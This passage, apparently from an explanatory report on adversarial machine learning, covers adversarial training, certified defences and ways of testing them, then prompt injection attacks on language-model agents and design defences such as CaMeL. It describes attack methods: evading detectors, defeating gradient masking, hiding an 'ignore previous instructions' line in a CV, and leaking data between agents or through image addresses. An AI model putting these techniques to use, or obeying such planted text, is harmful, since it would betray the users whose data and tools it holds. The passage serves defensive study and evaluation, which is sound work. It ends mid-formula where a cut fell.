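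Other researchers blame high-dimensional geometry. Suppose each of 10,000 features follows a standard normal distribution, and a model is wrong on the 1% of inputs that lie furthest in one direction. Those errors begin 2.33 units from the centre. A typical input is about 100 units from the centre, but moving it only about 2.33 units in the right direction would make the model wrong. A theorem about the normal distribution shows that no other arrangement of the errors would keep a typical input further from them. Even an error rate of one in a million would increase the distance to only 4.75 units. An accurate model could therefore have an error close to almost every input.

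Real pictures do not follow a normal distribution, so the exact figures do not apply to them. The number of dimensions also cannot explain why some networks keep 71% accuracy under attack and others fall to 0% on the same CIFAR-10 pictures.

The 2026 proposal of Salvatore and colleagues replaces the dimension of the input with a property of the network. For each class they consider the set of all possible pictures that the network places in it with more than 90% confidence. They then estimate how many dimensions the set has, meaning roughly how many independent ways its members can vary. One of their measures is

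(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the members vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k. Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class gave about 10. The standard network's set gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and samples from it looked like random noise.

A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every picture. In a simplified model, each dimension that the set lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random picture. The squared distance was about 500 for sets with few dimensions and about 50 for sets with all 3,072 dimensions. By this account, a picture of a dog is easy to turn into a "cat" because it is probably close to a picture that the network confidently labels "cat".

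Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found, as they had predicted, that the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, further from random pictures. The sets of the most robust still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of their narrowest classes, such as deer and horses, samples that had started as noise became recognisable animals. The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. Its set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

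These results are correlations, and training a network to be robust might reduce the dimensions without that reduction being what makes it robust. The two measurements also overlap because of how the researchers collected samples, which was to start from random noise and change it until the network was confident. If very small changes are enough, the samples stay as varied as the noise, and the method automatically gives both a short distance and a high dimension. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have sets with fewer dimensions, so a stronger test would be to train networks that way and then attack them.

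## Hardening a model and testing whether the defence holds

A developer can make a model harder to fool by attacking it with altered inputs during training and teaching it the correct answers for them. This method is called adversarial training, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as the most widely studied family of defences against evasion.

The toy spam filter can show a single step of adversarial training. The prize message got through with a score of 0.45 after the spammer added "meeting" and "agenda". Suppose the developer writes that message before the spammer does, labels it as spam and trains the filter on it once, with a step size of 0.5. The bias and the weights of the message's four words each rise by 0.5 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.27. The message then scores 0.76, so the filter blocks it. But a genuine message containing "meeting" and "agenda" now scores 0.05 instead of 0.02,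 and many such steps could cause the filter to block real mail.

### Training on the worst case

A spammer can respond with different words, so the developer has to attack the updated filter and train again. Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim of this process as follows:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all training items (x, y), of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) that any δ within the budget can cause

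Ordinary training minimises L(θ, x, y), the loss on the unaltered item. In adversarial training, an attacker first finds the most damaging change for the current parameters, and the developer looks for parameters that make even that change fairly harmless. Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of pictures, the training program does the following:

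1. It attacks every picture, using the model's current parameters.
2. It calculates the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels.
3. It changes the parameters to lower that loss.
4. It discards the altered pictures, which no longer match the new parameters, and moves on to the next batch.

Training against a ten-step attack takes 11 gradient calculations per update, ten for the attack and one for the parameters. Ordinary training takes only one, so a run that would have taken a day takes about 11. Using a one-step attack reduces this to about two days, but the network can learn to defeat only one-step attacks and remain open to any attack that takes more steps. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. At the smallest of four attack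 budgets, a one-step method called N-FGSM gave 22.7% robust accuracy and ten-step training gave 23.8%. At the largest, the ten-step network still had 4.1% and the N-FGSM network had 0%.

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a picture of a cat or a dog has one strong feature, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs but has the wrong sign in 10% of pictures. It also has 10,000 weak features, which average +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The weak features of a cat add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so a model that uses only their sum is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.04, the average sum for cats drops to −200 and the model's accuracy drops to 2.3%. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time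 with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours the second model, whose clean accuracy is nearly eight points lower.

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues concluded that this trade-off is inherent and does not come from poor training. Others have argued that better methods can reconcile the two goals. In the example, the loss is unavoidable only because the strong feature is sometimes wrong. People reliably recognise cats despite small changes to the pixels, so real pictures presumably contain better features that current training does not find.

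### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares hardened image classifiers using a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, and the fourth is the Square attack. Bunzel analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table shows the most robust model for each test, alongside the best clean accuracy of any ordinarily trained model.

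| Pictures | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four robust models come from a 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues, and the leaderboard had no entry newer than 2024. The ranking is not quite settled, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. The two rankings may rely on different columns of the leaderboard. An older copy, which Carlini used in *Initial Query*, has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

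The last column of the table overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Where Bunzel could compare models with the same design, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Some of the improvement in robustness has required far more data. The leading CIFAR-10 model of 2023 reached 71.1% robust accuracy after training on an extra 50 million artificial images, 1,000 times as many as in the original training set.

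Robust accuracy of 75% is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can try repeatedly. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If an attacker can choose among unrelated pictures and the model withstands the attack on 75.3% of them, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.753⁴, or 68%. Such a defence would hardly hinder a spammer with a million messages to send, but it would matter more to someone who has a single chance to get past a camera.

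The figures also apply only to the budget the developers trained for. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks under several distance measures and found that worst-case robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy under the usual measure.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificates

AutoAttack can show that a model fails, but passing the test does not prove that the model is robust, because a better attack may exist. A certified defence gives a proof of robustness for each prediction. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 work by Cohen and colleagues as an example. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The network classifies all the copies, and the system returns the most common answer.

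If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change has an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90% of copies get the label "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

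R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof considers the worst possible network. An attacker who changes the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the attacker gains most if all the "cat" copies lie on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight across it. The share of "cat" then falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), while the share of "dog" rises from Φ(−1.28) to Φ(−1.28 + d/σ). The two are equal when d/σ is 1.28, which gives d = 0.64. Any smaller change leaves "cat" in the majority.

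More noise gives a larger radius if the votes stay the same, but it obscures the picture, so the votes become less decisive and clean accuracy falls. The developer must also estimate p₁ from a limited number of copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius rises to about 1.9, but the network has to run 100,000 times to certify one picture.

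The proof makes no assumption about how the network works, so a developer can place a program that removes noise in front of it and treat the two as one classifier. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the most surprising result in the field. He compared one diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, with six years of work on training robust networks.

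A radius of 0.64 covers very little, however. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture, each can change by only 0.0016, less than half of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1, which is outside the certificate. The small sticker used earlier to compare measures of distance has an L2 size of about 35. Rotating or cropping the picture, or putting on a wig, also changes the numbers by much more than the radius allows. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a picture of a dog that the system confidently classifies as a cat can get one too. It also applies only to the vote, so it doesn't hold if a company saves computing time by running the network once on the original picture.

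### Why cleaning and detection so often failed

Adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy, so many researchers looked for defences that didn't change the model. Some cleaned each input, for example by blurring or compressing it, to remove the attacker's changes. Others trained a second model to detect and reject adversarial examples. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later work showed to be ineffective. They say that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so researchers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen in one paper.

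The usual mistake was to test the defence against an attacker who had never heard of it. The developers made adversarial examples for the unprotected model, passed them through the cleaner or detector, and reported how many it stopped. A real attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the search:

choose δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ × D(x + δ)

where D is the detector's level of suspicion and λ sets how much importance the attacker gives it. Biggio and colleagues had used a similar second term in 2013 to make malicious PDF files resemble legitimate ones.

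The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01 shows how little a detector may hinder an attacker. The coordinated change of 0.02 per pixel often makes one pixel brighter and its neighbour darker. Suppose a detector divides the picture into pairs of neighbouring pixels and rejects it if the differences within the pairs are unusually large. In about half of the pairs, both weights have the same sign, so the best change moves both pixels in the same direction. An attacker who changes only those pairs leaves every difference as it was, so the detector can't pick up the change. The score falls by 1 instead of 2, which is still enough to change the answer for any picture that scored below 1.

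### Hidden gradients

Some developers attacked the complete system and still got a false result, because the defence made the gradient useless without making the model harder to fool. If someone multiplies all the weights of the linear classifier by 20, its answers stay the same. A picture that scored 1 now scores 20, and the coordinated change lowers the score by 40 instead of 2, so the attack works as well as before. But the sigmoid of 20 is 0.999999998, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as 1. The calculated loss and gradient are then zero, so a program that follows the gradient leaves the picture unchanged, and the developer concludes that the model is robust. Dividing the score by 20 before calculating the gradient lets the program find the attack again.

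Rounding can also hide a gradient. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears, and the calculated gradient is zero. But changing every pixel by 0.02 pushes about a fifth of them over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the original classifier's score falls by about 2, as it would without rounding. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding and use it against the whole system. If a defence alters each picture at random, the gradient is different every time, but the attacker can average it over many runs.

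In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to Carlini's summary, most were ineffective and had only stopped existing attack programs from working. Defences continued to fail in the same way. The late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard included four published defences with accuracy between 89% and 94% on unmodified inputs but below 2% under attack.

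Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero.

### A testing procedure

Only an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, shows what a determined attacker could do. A developer can test a defence this way in five steps.

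1. **State the budget.** Before the test, write down the threat model, including the measure of distance and the number of attempts. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the limits that the defence happens to withstand.

2. **Attack the whole system.** The attack should include every cleaner, detector and threshold between the input and the final decision. It succeeds only if the input gets past all of them.

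3. **Design the attack for the defence.** Carlini, Rando and colleagues divide this work into four parts. The tester first gets the defended model to run on a single input, then replaces or approximates any part that has no usable gradient. A one-step attack checks that the gradient points in a useful direction, and an attack with many steps follows. The second part is often the hardest. If nothing gives a usable gradient, the tester can use attacks that need only the model's answers.

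4. **Raise the budget until the defence must fail.** With pixels from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. A ten-class model cannot then be right more than 10% of the time on a balanced test. If it still seems to do better, the attack is faulty. In a sound test, accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* went from 47% to 33%, 22% and 11% at four increasing budgets.

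5. **Let outsiders try.** Someone who has spent six months building a defence wants it to work and, as Carlini pointed out in the interview, finds it hard to switch to wanting to break it. Researchers also gain little from doing so, because no conference wants a paper about an idea that failed. A company can give the job to a separate team and reward it for success. Outsiders need the code and the model's parameters, since a defence that works only while its design is secret may fail when the design leaks.

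RobustBench is a faster alternative to adaptive testing for some models. Its maintainers consider adaptive tests valuable but too slow to standardise, so they run the same attacks on every model and restrict the kinds of model they accept. The score is therefore much less informative for a defence that does not meet those restrictions.

### Signs of a bad test

Several results should make a reader doubt a claim of robustness, even without access to the model.

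- Accuracy goes up under attack. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated this with a defence from a leading security conference. The model was right on 92% of ordinary pictures, and on 100% of a small sample when the defence's own authors' attack altered them. The attack was moving the pictures in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.
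- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps, or a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The stronger attack has more information or more attempts, so if it does worse, it is probably not working.
- Random noise causes errors on pictures that the attack could not change. An attack that searches properly within the same budget should find those errors too.
- Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops. More steps, or more random starting points, might have brought it lower.
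- The only attacks are older than the defence and have not changed to suit it.
- The report leaves out clean accuracy. A detector that rejects every picture is perfectly robust and useless.

Software can check for some of these signs. *Auto-ART* includes a test that detected hidden gradients in 11 of 12 model configurations known to have them. With such a small sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

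### Testing language models

A language model has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 budget used for images. An attacker can send any text, hold a long conversation or invent a role for the model to play. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes defences much harder to test. Automated searches find better attacks on image models than people do, but experienced people were still better at attacking language models in early 2025, so a developer could not rely on an automated test alone.

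It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that an attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to misclassify the answer, so a successful attack is recorded as a failure. A defence that uses the same judge to filter its answers would get a perfect score even if it let harmful answers through. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

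Prompt injection is somewhat easier to measure, because a tester can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for agents. Five almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini. When the attacks adapted, they began to succeed against four of the five. The exception, Progent, works outside the model by limiting what the agent may do.

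The number of attempts matters for prompt injection as much as the size of the change does for pictures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced results for models available in July 2026. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. If the attempts against Sol had been independent, at least one of fifteen would have succeeded about 38% of the time, so some situations must be much easier to attack than others. An attacker who learns which situations these are could succeed more often than the average rate. Schneier considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

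### Using AI systems as testers

Few people know how to design adaptive attacks, so it would help if AI agents could do it. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether they can on 75 image defences, 51 of them real research code and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent counted as breaking a defence if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the agent that did best on the exercises broke 75% of them but only about 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 to run in the required form and obtained some kind of gradient for 22, but a one-step attack worked on only 13. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one, the sum of the pixels, which gave no useful direction. None of the agents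 broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have.

The results improved quickly. In the final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented in July 2025, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences. The current figures are probably higher, because AI agents have since become far better at software work. *Claudini* (2026) also suggests this, since its agents devised new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed the published ones they started from.

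In 2025, an agent's failure to break a defence was weak evidence that the defence was robust, because outdated software was enough to stop the agent. A success is much more useful, because anyone can check it by running the altered pictures through the model. Each attempt in the March study cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a developer could afford to run an agent against every new version of a model before asking human experts to try.

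### Carlini's assessment of progress

A cautious estimate in the *Adversarial Mind* interview was that papers Carlini co-wrote had probably broken more defences for image classifiers than all other papers combined. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024, Carlini said that more than 9,000 papers in ten years had made very limited progress on one small problem, and that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had plateaued after 2020.

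Progress in robust accuracy has slowed a great deal since 2020, but "plateau" is a little too strong for the figures now available. On the RobustBench test, the network by Mądry and colleagues had 44.0% robust accuracy, and the best network of October 2020 had 65.9%, a gain of 22 points in about three years. The next four years added only nine points, to reach 75.3%, but that still reduced the share of pictures on which an attacker succeeds by more than a quarter.

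In his 2022 slides, Carlini compares machine learning security with cryptography. He writes that the encryption standard AES was "basically perfect" within six years, while after a similar time machine learning researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. But he credits them with learning how to test defences properly when they make the effort. Cakar, a student who wrote up a later lecture by Carlini at Harvard, reproduces a table of how much work an attack must take before researchers call a system secure. The figure is 2¹²⁸ operations in cryptography, where an attack that needs half as many counts as a break, and 2¹ in machine learning.

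Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, expect language models to make matters worse because researchers have moved to harder problems before solving the simple one. They retitled the 2026 version of their paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They acknowledge that newer models are harder to attack, but they consider this progress against typical attacks and see hardly any against the worst case. Some other researchers reply that the field is finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones.

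Carlini does not think the picture problem matters much for security. Researchers chose it because it was well defined, and any problem they really want to solve is harder. In the 2022 slides, he is more hopeful about attacks that someone might actually carry out, where "we still have a chance", and he calls for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

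## Limiting the damage a fooled model can do

Hardening a model makes attacks fail more often, but some will still succeed. The harm then depends on what the system lets the model do. An attacker who fools a model that only writes summaries can mislead the person reading them. If the model can also send email and make payments, the attacker may be able to steal data or money.

### Hidden text in a job application

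David C of the NCSC explains prompt injection with the example of a recruitment system. Its developers give a language model each applicant's CV and tell it to score whether the CV meets the requirements of a job. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

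A parameterised query works because a database treats commands and values differently, and David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction. It receives the developers' instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the likely next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) adds that SQL, unlike ordinary language, has a formal grammar that lets a program find where a command ends and a value begins. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

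David C therefore suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a web service may be able to open every customer's files. If one customer requests another's file and the service checks only its own access, it hands the file over. Developers can fix this by making the service check the customer's permissions instead. A language model that reads email has a similar problem, but David C calls it inherently confusable because it cannot reliably identify whose request it is carrying out.

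He advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can use any tool the model controls, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, they may have to do without a language model. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

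### Marking data inside the model

Developers have tried to help models tell instructions from data by putting untrusted text between tags, or by training models to give priority to the developers' instructions. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the phrase in endless ways. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, a 2024 paper, tested nine language models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for doing this. Neither better prompts nor fine-tuning produced a model that reliably separated instructions from data and was still very useful.

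*ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In ASIDE, the company running the model labels each piece of text as instruction or data, and the program rotates the embeddings of the data by 90 degrees. An attacker can type a fake tag but cannot undo the rotation by changing the wording. Of the eight angles tested on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees worked best, with a separation score of 71.4%.

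ASIDE shows that developers can build a distinction into the input, so David C's description does not fit every possible model. But the model still has to learn from training how to treat rotated text, and a score of 71.4% is far from the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that marking, detecting and isolating untrusted text only partly reduce the risk.

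### Six design patterns

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to build the system so that this does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

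| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's request | The agent cannot handle requests the developers did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it sees any outside data, and software allows no others | Change the content of a planned call | The agent cannot choose its next step from what it finds |
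| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document | The task must divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns | The planning model cannot see what the other has read |
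| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Falsify values that the program uses | The program must allow for every likely result |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step | The model cannot refer back to the request |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Under plan-then-execute, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to John's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change what the email says.

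A fixed list of tools gives less protection if the plan doesn't also fix what the tools act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan allows only a search command and a move command. Planted text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about email, where an attacker can leak data in a plausible-looking message if the agent is allowed to send mail.

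Map-reduce suits the recruitment system. A separate copy of the model reads each CV and returns only a number, and ordinary code sorts the numbers. Text hidden in a CV cannot lower a rival's score or make the system send an email. But it can still raise the applicant's own score, which was the aim of the attack.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines the code-then-execute and dual LLM patterns. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a short program. In a slightly simplified form, a user has asked the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

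```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = ask_reader("Extract Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
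3. A second model reads the messages and extracts an address. This quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into the variable `email`.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy written in code. The policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

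Suppose someone posts a message in the channel telling AI agents to delete all files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but the program contains no command for deleting files, and the model cannot add one. As in a parameterised query, the program's structure is fixed before the system reads any untrusted text.

The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return a false address. The program would then send the attacker the meeting details, or a confidential file if that was what the user had asked it to send. The policy in step 5 is meant to prevent this, for example by forbidding the program to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted message. Somebody has to write such policies and fit them to the user's work.

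CaMeL puts the separation in the software around the model, so it does not refute David C's argument, which concerns what happens inside the model. He cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design.

### Measured security and loss of usefulness

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

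The loss can be much larger on other kinds of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

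The same researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams, and on this version CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without a defense, the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, so the test can't show how much CaMeL would help GPT-5.5 against better attacks.

The attacks that still succeeded all relied on untrusted text becoming a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and pasted a summary of them into a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model trusted the whole request, including an instruction hidden in the database, and emailed the data to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass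 instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but task completion on the maintenance benchmark fell by another 3.2 points.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model is not allowed to see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write programs with branches for whatever might appear there. These programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in the AgentDojo programs. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the defence. An attacker could also exploit an existing branch. If the program had a branch for closing any cookie notice, a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious website.

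Other designs give up some certainty to remain more useful. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads untrusted material and passes only short hints to another that can act. This design preserved much of the agent's usefulness but has no formal guarantee. *AgentVisor* (2026) inspects each tool call and lets the agent correct a rejected one. The paper reports that 0.65% of attacks succeeded and that usefulness fell by 1.45% on average.

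Narisetty and colleagues warn that most such figures come from fixed sets of attacks, which had also made many defences inside the model look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. But this was a single handwritten attack on a small model, and the wording meant to fool Progent may have made the agent less likely to obey the attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind.

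### A mail assistant that reads strangers' messages

In October 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI mail assistants as well as people. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that an attacker might want such an assistant to leak private information, send messages in the user's name, or delete or hide mail. The attacker only needs to send an email or a calendar invitation.

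Suppose a user says, "Dana has proposed a meeting. Put it in my calendar and reply that I'll be there." A design based on the dual LLM pattern could divide the permissions like this:

| Action | Planning model | Model that reads the mail | User's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Dana's message | Can request it | Receives only that message | Not needed |
| Add a calendar event | Can request it | Cannot | Needed if the details come from a stranger |
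| Send a reply | Can request it | Cannot | Always needed |
| Move or delete mail | Only if the user asked | Cannot | Always needed |
| Save something to memory | Only the user's own words | Cannot | Needed |
| Open links or load remote images | Cannot | Cannot | Not offered |

The planning model writes the steps before Dana's message is opened, and takes the reply address from the user's contacts. The reading model returns a date, a start time and a length, and the software rejects anything else. If the message contains hidden instructions, the worst result is a meeting at the wrong time. This follows the rule Willison and Bista discussed. A stranger can put text in front of the user but cannot search the user's mailbox or send mail from it, so a model reading that text should not be able to either. The ban on remote images blocks a less obvious way to steal data. An attacker can hide stolen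 data in an image's web address, and loading the image sends that address to the attacker's server.

Before sending anything, the assistant shows the user the recipient, the full text and any attachments. It does this for messages to coworkers too, because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an attacker could use the assistant to ask a coworker to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so the software should remove them before showing the message. People who get too many confirmation requests learn to click without reading, so the software should ask only about actions with real consequences and reject bad plans automatically. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the program before it runs, against rules such as never sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds a path through the program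 that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planning model, which tries again.

The design works less well if the user says, "Reply with whatever information the sender wants." The sender then decides what the assistant looks for, and could use a hidden instruction to request confidential plans. Tags showing who may read each piece of information would let the software block a reply containing those plans, but it would also block some harmless replies until the user approved them. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

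Two other attacks remain possible. If the user asks for a summary, planted text can make the summary false, and limiting the assistant's actions will not prevent that. A user might also paste a stranger's text into a request, and the planning model would treat that text as the user's own instructions. The interface can reduce this risk by treating pasted text as data unless the user says otherwise.

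David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every use of a tool. For the mail assistant, the log should also record the plan, the source of each value, the actions the software refused and exactly what the user approved. Refused actions are especially useful because attackers usually need several attempts to succeed. If messages from one sender lead to three refusals in an hour, the provider can hold back that sender's mail and investigate before an attempt works. The log will contain private mail, so it needs protection.

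### When ordinary controls are enough

The same approach can work for evasion and poisoning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most companies should first try controls outside the model, and supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. Their error rates are

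ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

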